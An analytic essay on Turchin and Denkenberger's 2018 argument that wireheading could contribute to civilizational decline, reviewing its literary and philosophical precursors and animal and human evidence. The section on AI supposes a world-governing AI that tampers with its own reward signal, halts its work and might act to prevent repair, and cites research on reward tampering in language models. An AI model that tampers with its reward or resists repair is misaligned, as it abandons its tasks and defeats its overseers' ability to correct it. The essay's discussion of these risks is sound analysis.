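# Turchin's argument that wireheading could contribute to civilizational decline

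## The idea of a civilization undone by pleasure, up to November 2018

Wireheading means stimulating the brain's reward system directly, without the activity it evolved to encourage. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, argued that technology keeps making wireheading stronger, cheaper and easier to get, and that people who have it may stop working, having children and looking after their health. If enough people did so, the result could be civilizational decline, a lasting fall in a society's population, health and ability to maintain itself. They thought it very unlikely that wireheading alone would cause human extinction, and doubted that it could explain why we see no alien civilizations.

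Almost every part of this was in print before 2018, some of it for half a century.

### The terms

The reward system is the set of connected brain regions that make an activity feel good and make an animal repeat it. The usual image of wireheading comes from the rats that James Olds and Peter Milner fitted with electrodes in 1954, which repeatedly pressed a lever for a pulse of current. Turchin and Denkenberger also trace the word to those rats, but Taylor (2012), in *Wireheading*, notes that it comes from Larry Niven's science fiction. In a 1969 Niven story, a detective finds his friend dead in a locked apartment with a transformer plugged into his head. The man apparently starved while current ran through the pleasure centre of his brain.

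People now use "wireheading" in a narrow and a wide sense. LessWrong's *Wireheading*, a reference page on a discussion site about rationality and AI, gives the narrow sense as applying electric current to the brain's reward centre, and the wide sense as any method of getting the good feeling without the thing we value. Turchin and Denkenberger use the wide sense, which includes alcohol, gambling, computer games and the "likes" on social networks. This makes examples easy to find but the claim less precise, because their list of ways to stimulate the pleasure centres also includes art and parties, which nobody expects to end a civilization.

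Reward has two parts: wanting, the drive to get something, and liking, the pleasure of having it. A person can want something without liking it, as when a heavy smoker craves the next cigarette but hardly enjoys it. In *Wirehead Hedonism*, an undated page on the site wireheading.com, the philosopher David Pearce reports one view of the chemistry, in which dopamine underlies wanting while certain opioid receptors have more to do with pleasure. According to LessWrong's page, most forms of wireheading proposed so far may only drive a person to continue, without making the person happy. So a society could in principle ruin itself for something that nobody much liked. Turchin and Denkenberger mention the distinction in one sentence and draw no conclusions from it.

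A superstimulus is an artificial stimulus that triggers an evolved response more strongly than anything in the ancestral environment did. In *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*, Yudkowsky (2007) gives the example of a candy bar, which contains more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than any food a hunter-gatherer could find. It therefore suits human taste buds better than the healthy foods that taste buds evolved to pick out.

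The alien side of the subject goes back to the physicist Enrico Fermi. Miller (2006) recounts in *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox* that some time in the 1940s, Fermi's colleagues reasoned that the galaxy has 100 billion stars, that an intelligent species could colonize all of it in a few million years, and that aliens should therefore be common. Fermi asked where everybody was. The Fermi paradox is the mismatch between the many chances the universe seems to offer for intelligent life and the lack of any sign of it beyond our own.

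The economist Robin Hanson reframed the puzzle in *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998), which starts from the observation that space near us looks dead. Any given piece of dead matter must then have an astronomically low chance of ever producing life that lasts and expands. Hanson calls whatever makes the chance so low the Great Filter. It might be behind us, for instance at the step from single-celled to multicellular life, one of the examples in the Alignment Forum's *Great Filter*. It might also be ahead of us, as something that happens to species after they learn to build radios, and this is where wireheading would belong if it is any part of the filter.

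In the 2018 text, Turchin and Denkenberger write about "reward hacking", a "super-drug" and the Fermi paradox. They do not use "superstimulus" or "Great Filter", which are other writers' terms for the same subject.

### The sleg, the Great Temptation and the candy bar

The oldest version that Turchin and Denkenberger cite is *The Final Circle of Paradise*, a Soviet novel by Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, published in 1965 and translated into English in 1976. The Strugatskys were still faithful communists at the time, and they wrote it as a critique of consumer society and its effects on people. The drug in the novel, the sleg, is an electronic device that anyone can build from an ordinary radio. It produces hallucinations so pleasant that users do not want to return to reality and die of exhaustion. Turchin and Denkenberger liken it to a controlled lucid dream and note that users may kill anyone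 who interrupts them.

Aldous Huxley had already imagined a population that lives on a pleasure drug. In *Brave New World*, the state pays two thousand pharmacologists and biochemists to work on soma, which keeps the state stable. The sleg, by contrast, needs no state or factory. It spreads as a set of instructions, which the police cannot seize at a border, and Turchin and Denkenberger carried this feature over into their account of a super-drug.

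The Strugatskys also gave the sleg a defender. In a passage that heads the last part of the 2018 text, Rimayer tells the hero, Zhilin, that Zhilin has never lived as brightly as he did that day in the bathtub, under the sleg. Zhilin asks whether his forty years of space, schools and fights with fascists and gangsters were all for nothing. Rimayer answers that nothing in history goes to waste, and that Zhilin lived to see the sleg while others who fought did not. Zhilin can hardly reply that the experience was poor, since he has just had it. He needs an objection about what happens to everyone else, such as a shrinking, neglected population.

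In 1998, members of a mailing list connected pleasure machines with our failure to find aliens. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, developed the connection in an essay answering the website Edge's question for 2006, "What is your dangerous idea?" He thinks the aliens "just get addicted to computer games" rather than blowing themselves up.

Miller argues that animals follow cues that used to go along with reproductive success, such as the taste of rich food or the look of a healthy mate, rather than perceiving that success directly. Technology can serve real fitness, but Miller thinks it is even better at delivering the cues alone, because they are easier to produce. Soda costs less than fresh juice, watching *Friends* takes less effort than having friends, and filming a voyage across the galaxy is far easier than making one. Such products also improve much faster than people evolve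 resistance to them. Miller calls this the Great Temptation and supposes that every technological species faces it. He suspects that most of them die out gradually, as they give more of their time and resources to pleasure and less to their children.

His evidence is thin. He observes that inventors around 1900 produced cars, aeroplanes and vacuum cleaners, whereas the companies with the most patents in 2005 included IBM, Canon, Micron and Intel, which he counts as virtual entertainment. But much of what those companies patent is used in offices, factories and telescopes.

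Miller also saw a possible problem with his explanation. Personality is partly heritable, so some lineages will resist the temptation and outbreed the rest. He names religious fundamentalists and anti-consumerist activists as already doing this, and expects that "practical-minded breeders will inherit the earth". Their counterparts on a few other planets may have done the same. If so, the Great Temptation delays expansion into space and changes who does it, but does not account for the permanent silence he set out to explain.

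His essay also doesn't explain why the temptation would keep growing once it is strong enough to sell. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, supplied a reason the next year. His example is an online game with a monthly fee. Its makers have a reason not to ruin their players, because a player who loses his job cannot pay. That alone might lead to games that are fun for most players and harm only an unlucky few. But game makers also compete with each other. If a company can make its game 5% more addictive, Yudkowsky writes, it may take 50% of a rival's customers, and the rival then has to respond in kind. The figures are illustrative and he cites no data for them, but the argument does not depend on them. Each seller needs to be only slightly more tempting than the next, and nothing in that competition stops them at the point where customers start to suffer. He cites candy bars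 as evidence that sellers do go past that point.

Yudkowsky argues that people can't simply keep refusing superstimuli because each refusal uses up some of their limited willpower, and a superstimulus probably uses it up faster. Human willpower evolved against ancestral temptations, and it had to stay limited because an ancestor with too much of it could starve himself for the gods. Yudkowsky suggests that the populations of rich countries may be shrinking because sellers offer ever more tempting alternatives to children, while changing diapers is only as attractive as it always was. He closes with a line from Simon Funk's online novel *After Life*, in which the human species "was simply marketed out of existence", and labels this an argument from fictional evidence.

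In the comments, readers found a weak point in Yudkowsky's argument that competition between sellers leads to ruin. One had never bought *World of Warcraft* because he expected to become addicted to it, and he reasoned that if enough people are like him, games that grow too addictive will lose customers. Another reported that economists who model such cases keep finding that giving people ways to control themselves is enough, unless they underestimate how bad their problem is. A third replied that nearly every addiction therapy begins with people admitting that they underestimated their problem. Competition between sellers therefore leads to ruin only to the extent that people fail to foresee their own weakness, and neither Yudkowsky nor his readers had a measure of how often that happens.

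### Writers who welcomed some of it

Others were hopeful about the same technology. Pearce wants to abolish all suffering, and in *Wirehead Hedonism* he complains that the images of Huxley's soma and the rat at its lever have spoiled the public's idea of lifelong happiness. He calls drugs and electrodes "dirty and inelegant stopgaps" and would rather have genetic engineers raise the level around which a person's mood varies, so that people still feel better and worse but never feel bad. He denies that this would make anyone idle, since drugs that act on dopamine tend to increase exploration and willpower.

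Parts of Pearce's case would support the pessimists equally well. He holds that people tire of food, drink and sex but never of direct stimulation of the pleasure centres. He takes this to answer the worry that permanent bliss would be dull, but it also removes boredom as one of the checks on decline. He also expects births to become rare and carefully planned once medicine defeats ageing, because the Earth would otherwise fill up. Since Pearce's plan includes a low birth rate, the low birth rate that alarms Yudkowsky would not show by itself that anything had gone wrong.

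Jessica Taylor's paper, written for a university course in March 2012, recommends the electrode, or a safe and affordable successor to it. Taylor starts from the "hedonic treadmill", the idea that good and bad events change people's happiness for a while before it returns to a set point that differs from person to person. Drugs offer no lasting escape because users build up tolerance, but constant mild stimulation might raise the set point itself. Taylor compares the result to hypomania, a mild form of mania in which people are happier than normal and often more creative and driven, and concludes that wireheading would probably increase motivation. If so, a wireheaded population would look nothing like Huxley's. She asks for light regulation because she thinks heavy regulation would create a black market. The device would have a slider with a fixed maximum, and anyone who wanted a higher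 maximum would first have to spend a waiting period without the device, so that they would not be under stimulation when they chose it.

Taylor's argument does not fully answer the fear of decline. Her human evidence comes largely from severely ill psychiatric patients, as reported in a popular 1986 book, and she acknowledges that one woman became addicted to her implant. Hypomania is also a doubtful guide, because Taylor herself lists poor decisions among its effects. The larger problem is that she and the pessimists have different devices in mind, so she could be right about hers without showing that theirs is safe. Her device holds mood steady while the user carries on with ordinary life, whereas the rat's lever gives a reward only when the rat presses it, and the pressing crowds out everything else.

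Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, asked a different question: how common should we expect wireheading to be, among animals, people and artificial minds? Tomasik (2014) defines it as faking one's own reward signals and tentatively concludes that it may not be very common. Simple creatures do not know how to do it. Cleverer ones can work out that it would damage things they care about. He puts this in a formula. A purely selfish agent maximizes its own happiness, the sum of its future rewards with later ones discounted:

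H(me) = Σₜ dₜ · rₜ

where rₜ is the reward at time t and dₜ the discount factor. A parent of two maximizes something more like

U = H(me) + 0.5 · H(child 1) + 0.5 · H(child 2)

If the parent were offered a machine that would make her perfectly happy and convince her that her children were happy too, she would refuse it. In a made-up example, all three start at 10, so U is 20. In the machine, the parent would rise to 14 and the neglected children would fall to 4 each, lowering U to 18. She would believe the children were still at 10 and that U was 24. But she has to decide before she enters, when she still expects the machine to lower U.

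This is a good argument about a single, informed choice, but it is much weaker against a habit. Someone who keeps playing for one more hour never faces a decision in which the children drop from 10 to 4, and Tomasik grants that creatures can stumble into faked rewards, as they do with drugs. Near the end he passes on a friend's remark that society is moving "somewhat in the direction of wireheading", with junk food, films, video games and sex with birth control. Turchin and Denkenberger list him among the writers favourable to wireheading and report him as saying that humanity is moving towards global wireheading. They leave out the friend, the "somewhat" and his main conclusion.

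### The 2018 text

Turchin and Denkenberger write that there are almost no publications in English on the catastrophic risk of wireheading, though some exist in Russian. Besides the Strugatskys, the Russian works include a techno-opera by Victor Argonov in which crystals of artificial "love" tempt humanity to give up space exploration. Their reference list includes neither Miller's essay nor Yudkowsky's, the two closest English predecessors, but they were right that academics had written little. They added a survey of the technologies that might provide the stimulation, and tried to explain what would turn a private addiction into a danger to society.

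The manuscript is dated August 2018. Alexey Turchin gives his affiliations as Digital Immortality Now and the Foundation Science for Life Extension. David Denkenberger was at the University of Alaska Fairbanks and also belonged to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters. A disclaimer distinguishes the article's views from those of the last two organizations. The manuscript is plainly a draft, since the sentence meant to define a "reward-stimulating technology overhang" breaks off in a row of dots.

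Turchin posted the full text on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. A note at the top says that he had had the ideas in mind for years and needed feedback to improve the analysis. A copy of the page from May 2025 shows only 12 points from readers' votes and three comments. On LessWrong, Turchin posted only a link, on 12 November 2018, which has 3 points and 6 comments in an archive copy from August 2026. A link posted there the week before, to Nick Bostrom's paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", has 50 points and 17 comments. That paper is also about technology that could wreck a civilization.

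## The 2018 argument, from better pleasure technology to a declining population

Turchin and Denkenberger make their argument in pieces, between long lists of drugs and devices. In order, it has six steps:

1. Evolution shielded the reward system, so animals in nature cannot easily stimulate it without doing something useful.
2. Technology keeps adding ways around the shield and makes them cheaper.
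3. Some of these ways could spread as pure knowledge, and then nobody can stop them by cutting off supplies.
4. Heavy users damage their health, fertility, children, work and judgment.
5. Societies have absorbed earlier addictions because these spread slowly or caught only a minority.
6. Technology may now move too fast for societies to do so again.

The conclusion is that wireheading could contribute to civilizational decline. None of the six steps includes an estimate of the share of people who would succumb, so the argument can support the claim that this is possible, but not an estimate of how likely it is.

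### From a shielded brain to a recipe

Anatomy partly protects people from stimulating their reward centre directly, because it lies deep in the brain and few healthy people would have surgery to reach it. Turchin and Denkenberger add that species able to stimulate themselves have perhaps died out, though they name none. This protection was incomplete long before modern technology. They list alcohol, opium, overeating and gambling among the ancient ways to get pleasure without its biological purpose. Their argument therefore depends on technology weakening the protection much more than these did.

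They write that the number of methods is growing exponentially while the price falls, but they don't count the methods or track prices over time. Their best example is drugs. By the start of this century, chemists knew thousands of psychoactive substances and could partly predict how a new one would act. Dealers also have a reason to prefer stronger drugs, which earn more per kilogram and are easier to smuggle. In *The Acceleration of Addictiveness*, the essayist and investor Paul Graham (2010) gives a more general reason to expect the trend. He argues that technological progress means making things do more of what we want, and that the process that cures diseases also turned opium into heroin. If he is right, nobody can do much to slow the development of addictive things without also slowing useful progress.

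The case is weaker for electricity. Turchin and Denkenberger regard implants as the most powerful method, because users build up tolerance to chemicals but, they assert, not to current. But by their own figures, the surgery cost $30,000 to $50,000 in 2018, far too much for recreation. Devices that act from outside the skull could not target the reward centre alone, and one simple type causes no euphoria. They expect safer surgery and AI-assisted targeting to overcome these limits. Games and social networks avoid them, since a well-designed reward, typically some kind of score, needs no contact with the brain.

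Methods that spread purely as knowledge have a similar limitation. The clearest example is a dangerous game that teenagers teach each other, which involves no drug and has killed some of them. Meditation and rhythmic sound spread just as freely but are mostly mild. Home-made drugs would be stronger, and researchers had already engineered a yeast that makes an opioid. However, the yeast strain and the equipment for making one are physical things that authorities can control.

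Medical brain implants could make intense pleasure easy to spread, because patients who already had them would need only instructions for adjusting them. Turchin and Denkenberger also imagine future implants that users could move around within their brains. They expect users to shift these gradually towards the reward centre, as some people progress from light drugs to heavy ones. This is their best answer to the objection that nobody would choose brain surgery for pleasure, because these users would have got their implants for another reason.

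### From heavy users to a smaller population

The authors acknowledge that most of the harms they list are disasters for a person rather than for a civilization. They conclude from animal studies that wireheading does not inevitably lead to death by starvation. They rely instead on the number of other harms, including overdose, self-neglect, crime, poorer thinking and a lost ability to enjoy anything else. They think almost any addiction eventually becomes deadly because the user keeps seeking more until the habit damages something the body depends on, as when overeating leads to heart disease. But they concede that pure electrical stimulation would probably carry less risk of overdose because, unlike opiates, it would not affect breathing. Many of the drug deaths they cite are therefore a poor guide to what an electrode would do.

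The paper says surprisingly little about births, although its summary lists lower fertility first among the routes to collapse. Its account of harms gives fertility one sentence, about drugs that reduce the desire or ability to reproduce and damage users' children. Elsewhere, the paper suggests that sexbots might destroy the family and that a pet may satisfy the wish to look after something small. The lack of birth rates is a serious gap in an argument about population, because a habit that keeps people childless shrinks the next generation, unlike one that kills them at 60.

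Work is a harder case, because Turchin and Denkenberger expect machines to do much of it. They foresee many unemployed people living on a basic income, a regular payment from the state, and turning to cheap pleasures because they have time to fill and a growing range of legal drugs. A basic income would also remove a restraint that Yudkowsky noticed in the online game he discussed, whose makers lose a customer when a player loses his job and cannot pay. But if machines do the work, society also loses less when people stop working. Turchin and Denkenberger count lost work as a harm and mass unemployment as a cause, but do not discuss how mass unemployment reduces the harm of lost work.

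The 2018 paper argues that societies normally cope with new pleasures. It borrows a "law of techno-humanitarian balance" from A. Nazaretian, by which a society adapts to a new pleasure either by banning it or by building a lighter form of it into social life, as the French did with wine. The paper's counterexample is the native peoples of Siberia and America, whose numbers fell significantly after alcohol arrived. The example suits the argument well because these peoples had no customs for handling alcohol, but it is hard to interpret because conquest and imported diseases also struck many of them.

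Graham had made the same point about speed. He compares customs against smoking to antibodies and estimates that they took about 100 years to develop. He argues that customs will protect us less and less as new addictions appear, unless they can form faster. But societies did not collapse during that century, even though smoking shortened many lives. Slow adaptation would therefore lead to decline only if the new addiction did far more damage than tobacco before people responded. New pleasures can also displace worse ones. The 2018 text reports that Russians are drinking less as they find alternatives in games and social networks.

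### What a super-drug would need

Turchin and Denkenberger accept that most people never try hard drugs, although they know about them and could get them. A global catastrophe would therefore take a "super-drug", a form of wireheading that acts worldwide, over a human lifetime and on a large part of the population. They give eight criteria for one but do not score any real product against all eight. Heroin and a feed such as TikTok's do very differently:

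| Criterion | Heroin | Social-media feed |
|---|---|---|
| Consists of knowledge, or of materials that are easy to get | Mostly fails: smugglers have to move a product that police can seize | Partly meets: anyone with a phone can get it, but a company runs it |
| Simple to use | Partly meets: injecting puts people off | Meets: the next video simply appears |
| Slippery slope towards more stimulation | Meets: tolerance drives up the dose | Partly meets: watching brings more of the same, not clearly more pleasure |
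| Promotes its own sharing | Partly meets: some users recruit friends as customers | Meets: users send each other clips |
| Long-term effects are not obvious | Fails: its dangers are notorious | Met at first, less so now |
| Does not look bad at first glance | Fails | Meets |
| Overwhelms society's ability to control it | Fails so far: bans have not ended it, but few people use it | Undecided |
| Comes with a supporting ideology | Mostly fails: few people defend it as a way of life | Mostly fails: people use it without needing a philosophy |

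Heroin clearly meets only one of the eight criteria. A prescribed opioid painkiller would fit better because, as the authors note, the first pill raises no alarm. The criterion about long-term effects requires the damage to become visible after the habit is widespread but before anyone can organise a response. If a super-drug killed quickly, other people would avoid it, and if it killed very slowly, society would have time to adapt.

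European regulators have described features of TikTok that fit parts of the list. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the European Commission's preliminary finding that endless scrolling keeps "rewarding" users with new content and could put them into "autopilot mode". *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports a later preliminary finding, from November 2026, in which the Commission objects to the feed's "rabbit hole effect". The more a user interacts with one type of video, the Commission says, the more the feed recommends similar ones, including videos about sadness or body image. This is a slope of a sort, but a user led into sad videos is hardly moving towards euphoria. TikTok rejects both findings.

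A feed is also easier to control than the Strugatskys' sleg, because it has an owner whom regulators and courts can hold responsible. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos and could fine it up to 6% of its annual revenue, according to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. A Los Angeles jury found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. Meta has appealed, AP (2026) reports. Regulators and courts are slow, though. The TikTok investigation began more than two years before the November finding, which is still not final.

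The list's larger fault is that it contains no measure of harm. Coffee meets several of the criteria because it is easy to get, simple to use, sociable and harmless at first glance, yet Turchin and Denkenberger praise it as good for people. The criteria mostly describe how a pleasure spreads. Only the one about overwhelming society concerns the scale of the damage, and it restates the outcome that the other seven should help predict.

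### A danger that people want

The authors argue that wireheading differs from other global risks because people "would generally not be averse to succumbing to the danger" and might promote it. They imagine a "happiness pandemic" of escaped microbes that produce a euphoric drug, whose carriers would be glad to infect others. The claim that people would not be averse is hard to reconcile with the authors' remark that most people refuse hard drugs. Both can be true only if the super-drug looks harmless when people first try it, or if trying it changes their minds.

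They also think wireheading is less dangerous than pandemics in one respect. The effects of several simultaneous pandemics would add up, whereas artificial pleasures compete with each other, and a person who moves between them lives something like an ordinary varied life. They think most people would prefer this to pressing a button. Variety does protect people from ending up like the rat at its lever. But it protects the birth rate much less, because people who divide an evening among five entertainments have no more time for children than people who spend it on one.

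### The parts they give to AI

Turchin and Denkenberger first describe AI as the main player in a future entertainment industry. They treat the human reward response as an optimization problem that AI could solve separately for each person. They compare this to Facebook's algorithm, which they say deepens addiction by choosing what people see. The European complaint about viewing time concerns a simple version of this kind of optimization. Viewing time is a better measure of wanting than of liking, so a system that maximizes it could hold people's attention without giving them much pleasure.

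A more distant possibility is that a powerful, well-meaning AI with a faulty goal wireheads everyone because it concludes that pure pleasure is what humans want. The authors doubt that correct programming would fully remove the danger, because people with an obedient AI might keep asking it to make each situation a little better until they ended up wireheaded. The authors also expect uploads, human minds running on computers, to be especially prone to wireheading, since they would have more direct access to their own reward functions.

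In the last scenario, an AI that governs the world wireheads, rather than humans. It finds a way to set its own reward to maximum, abandons its useful work and halts, and the transport, home robots and medical implants under its control stop or misbehave. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines wireheading in AI as tampering with the process that measures reward, which is different from exploiting a badly chosen measure. The world-governing AI would be wireheading in this strict sense, unlike a feed that maximizes viewing time.

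Such an AI might not simply halt. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that an agent with an easy way to get high reward "won't be inclined to stop". It might neglect its job but keep acting, for instance to prevent anyone from repairing it. Whether or not it halts, this is a danger of depending on one machine, and it would exist even if no human misused a pleasure technology.

### Good wireheading and the proposed safeguards

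The authors do not want to ban the whole field, because they think fear of bad wireheading should not stop attempts to relieve unbearable suffering and depression. They describe a "good wireheading" that would support health, compassion, long-term planning and the pleasure of solving hard problems. It should be "good enough but not too good", because they believe that a person who feels too good can only stare at things. Gómez-Emilsson (2016) was bolder in *Wireheading Done Right*. He defined wireheads as beings who have changed their reward architecture to be happy all the time, and complained that few people seriously make the case for it.

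Turchin and Denkenberger distinguish good from bad wireheading partly by the "pleasure gradient", the rate at which pleasure P rises with dose d (dP/dd). If the gradient stays steep, even a very happy user gains a lot of pleasure by taking more. Turchin and Denkenberger mention tianeptine, an antidepressant that Russia eventually banned because larger doses gave gradually increasing euphoria. If pleasure instead peaks at some dose, going past it feels worse, so users settle near the peak on their own.

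This is a useful design rule, but it does not make a product safe. The peak might lie at a dose that already harms users or leaves them with no interest in having children. Yudkowsky's argument about competing sellers also applies, since a company with a more steeply rewarding product could take customers from one whose product stops being pleasant before it does harm. Perhaps for such reasons, the authors want users to self-administer good wireheading only under "some paternalistic entity".

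They discuss other safeguards only briefly. Legal restrictions could punish users and attach a stigma to new methods. If a method is only a set of instructions, punishing users makes more sense than trying to cut off supplies, but it also means policing what people do at home. A more radical proposal is to upgrade the human brain to prevent unlimited wireheading, so that people could explore pleasures without risking addiction. But the authors warn that "anything we create to interact with the brain" could become a way to stimulate reward, and that would include the upgrade. People would also have to accept the upgrade before they became addicted. Willpower already offers some protection, as do differences between brains that leave some people less prone to addiction.

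The text forecasts that an explosion of brain-stimulating technologies could come in the next 10 to 30 years, between 2028 and 2048. It bases this on the speed of progress in AI, neuroscience, implants and synthetic biology, without a calculation. It sets no date for a decline in population. It calls extinction "very unlikely" as a direct result of wireheading, since it is hard to imagine everyone doing the same thing at the same time. It also describes an indirect route, in which wireheading is one contributor to a collapse of civilization that could later end in extinction.

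A society that declined by that route until it could no longer run factories, hospitals and computer networks would also lose most of its wireheading, and the survivors might recover. The idea of a "reward-stimulating technology overhang" seems meant to address this problem, but its definition is also blank in Turchin's forum post. The next sentence only suggests that some methods might outlast a social collapse, for example if drug-producing plants survived. Feeds and implant clinics would not survive such a collapse.

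## The evidence, from the 1954 rat experiments to 2026

In the 1954 experiment, rats pressed a lever to stimulate certain areas of their own brains, but they did not press it until they died, as in the best-known image of wireheading. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, put electrodes in rats' brains and tested each rat in a box with a large lever. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, each press sent a brief pulse of current into the brain during a three-hour period and did nothing during a 30-minute period. The experimenters counted the 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. Four rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, pressed in 75 to 92% of the intervals with the current on and 6 to 21% with it off. At many other sites the current made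 no difference, and at some the rats avoided it.

Turchin and Denkenberger write in their introduction that the rats in Olds and Milner's 1954 experiment "eventually died from exhaustion", but a rat could not have starved in three hours. They also cite the experiment there for rats that pressed a lever for cocaine until they died, although it involved no cocaine. They correct the story in Section 4.1, explaining that Olds and Milner did not measure starvation and killed the rats to examine their brains.

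### What the electrodes did to rats

Later experiments are better evidence of how strong the drive can be. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, describes a rat that pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours to stimulate its hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. It then slept, woke and resumed at the same rate. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet to get the next few pulses of current. Well-fed rats endured more pain for the current than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours endured for food.

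How much a rat pressed depended heavily on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode further forward pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had access for one hour or all 24, apparently because that was enough. So some forms of direct stimulation are self-limiting, contrary to the 2018 abstract's claim that wireheading is "not self-limiting".

Rats did choose current over food in an experiment by Routtenberg and Lindy (1965). The experimenters gave hungry rats a short daily session with one lever for food and another for current. The rats could not eat at any other time. Those with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing for current and lost weight, while those with septal electrodes mostly pressed for food. Turchin and Denkenberger note that the experimenters stopped before any rat starved because they needed the animals alive for later study.

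The short session explains much of this result, because the rats had to divide a limited time between the two levers. Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous Opportunity for Reinforcing Brain Stimulation*, had avoided this conflict by making both food and stimulation available around the clock. Their rats pressed at high rates for up to three weeks but still ate and slept.

*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a newer experiment in which rats received continuous stimulation of a main reward pathway for up to six weeks. They lost weight at first, stabilized within one to three weeks and then gained weight while the current was still on. The researchers say this "unambiguously" refutes the idea that such stimulation overrides the need to eat. That claim is too strong, because the rats did not have to do anything to get the current.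 The experiment shows that the current itself does not ruin a rat's health or appetite. In the 1965 experiment, the danger came from the time rats spent pressing for the current instead of eating.

It is also unclear whether the rats enjoyed the stimulation. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, a review, notes that when experimenters switched on the same kind of electrode themselves, rats suddenly started eating, drinking, mating or caring for young. The review says the electrodes "certainly activated 'wanting'" but may not have caused much liking. This complicates both sides' arguments. Pessimists fear wanting without liking, but a device that increases wanting in general might also make its users want food, sex and children.

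### Monkeys with drugs and a patient with a dial

The strongest animal evidence for lethal self-stimulation comes from drugs. Johanson, Balster and Bonese (1976) let rhesus monkeys inject themselves with stimulants for 23 hours a day. In the passages that Turchin and Denkenberger quote, most of the animals on cocaine or one of three amphetamines died within five days, and all but one had died by day 15. Three of the five monkeys on diethylpropion, a weaker stimulant, survived the full 28 to 30 days, even though two of the animals took very large amounts.

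Turchin and Denkenberger summarize this as half of the monkeys dying in three to five days. That figure combines drugs with different death rates, and the difference matters more for their argument. Monkeys on the strongest stimulants were almost certain to die. One survivor, Animal 4029, ate little at first but returned to its normal intake by day 13 and kept eating while taking the drug. Another monkey never got back above 20% of its normal food intake, and Turchin and Denkenberger think it probably starved.

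The monkeys lived alone in cubicles less than 1.5 metres across, wearing harnesses that held the drug line in place. Peele and DeGrandpre (1998), in *Cocaine and the Concept of Addiction*, argue that such experiments nearly guarantee the result, because they give the animals a potent drug for no effort and nothing else to do. They write as advocates, but their comparisons are good. In one, a 1986 study, a modest restriction on access to cocaine kept rats alive. Rats with unlimited access all died within 28 days. Others had access in alternate hours, for a total of twelve hours a day, and none had died when the study ended after 90 to 120 days. These rats could easily have made up for the lost hours by pressing faster, but they took only a quarter as much cocaine as the unlimited group.

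Portenoy and colleagues (1986) describe the closest human parallel, a single patient with intractable pain. Her doctors had put an electrode in her thalamus, a brain region that relays sensory signals. The current also caused erotic feelings, though not orgasm, and short bursts at maximum strength heightened them. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial and tampered with the device to get more current. She sometimes begged her family to limit her access, then demanded the stimulator back.

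This case makes one of the 2018 paper's scenarios more credible, because the patient had the implant for a medical reason and discovered its other use later. She also kept going despite heart-rhythm problems and anxiety, which looks more like wanting than bliss. But we can't tell from one patient how many others would do the same. The US Food and Drug Administration approved deep brain stimulation, which uses implanted electrodes, for Parkinson's disease in 2002. Sixteen years later, Turchin and Denkenberger could still find only a few accidental cases of human wireheading.

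### Giving the animal something else to do

Since the 1980s, researchers have increasingly offered animals an alternative to the drug. Peele and DeGrandpre report that in one early study, rats in a large shared cage drank an eighth as much sweetened morphine as rats kept alone in small cages. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir and colleagues (2007) had rats choose between intravenous cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin. According to *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models*, 94% of them preferred the sweet water. The experimenters also tested 24 rats that had learned to prefer a lever that gave cocaine over one that gave nothing. When the second lever began to give saccharin, these rats quickly switched to it.

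Saccharin has no calories, so the result shows one superstimulus beating another rather than a healthy reward beating a drug. It supports Turchin and Denkenberger's point that artificial pleasures compete with each other and that the strongest drug won't necessarily win.

In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), Venniro and colleagues gave rats a more natural alternative to a drug. The rats could press for the drug or for time with another rat, and they chose company. NIDA, the US drug-abuse institute that ran the study, identifies the drugs as heroin and methamphetamine in *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019). Both sexes preferred company, at different doses, and so did rats that scored high on a measure of addiction. The preference weakened when the experimenters delayed the company or punished the rats for choosing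 it. That exception matters because human company usually involves delay and some risk of rejection, whereas a phone or a pill does not.

In *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained male rats to take cocaine or heroin, withheld the drug for a period and then exposed the rats to the cues that used to come with it. The rats poked the drug hole less if they had just spent 30 minutes with two young rats, but time with toy or anaesthetized rats had no effect. Of the 380 dopamine cells the researchers followed, 22% responded only to cocaine seeking, 17% only to contact with other rats and 9% to both. The first two groups inhibited each other, so social contact does more than occupy the rats' time.

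Some results point the other way. In *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration*, four monkeys chose between cocaine and food pellets, and chose cocaine more often as the dose rose. Food required ten times as many responses, which favored cocaine, but real life often favors drugs too. Company does not always protect against drug use either. *Friend of the Devil*, a review of social influences on drug use, reports that rats living in groups took less cocaine if their cagemates had never had any. According to *Dopamine Circuit Mechanisms of Addiction-Like Behaviors*, isolation and defeat by other animals generally increase later drug taking.

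Few animal experiments bear directly on children, the part of the argument that matters most for population. *The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse* describes a test in which mother rats choose between a compartment they associate with their pups and one they associate with cocaine. Mattson and colleagues (2001) found that mothers mostly preferred the pups' side about a week after giving birth, but mostly the cocaine side a week or so later. Offspring can therefore be more attractive than a strong drug, though perhaps only for a while.

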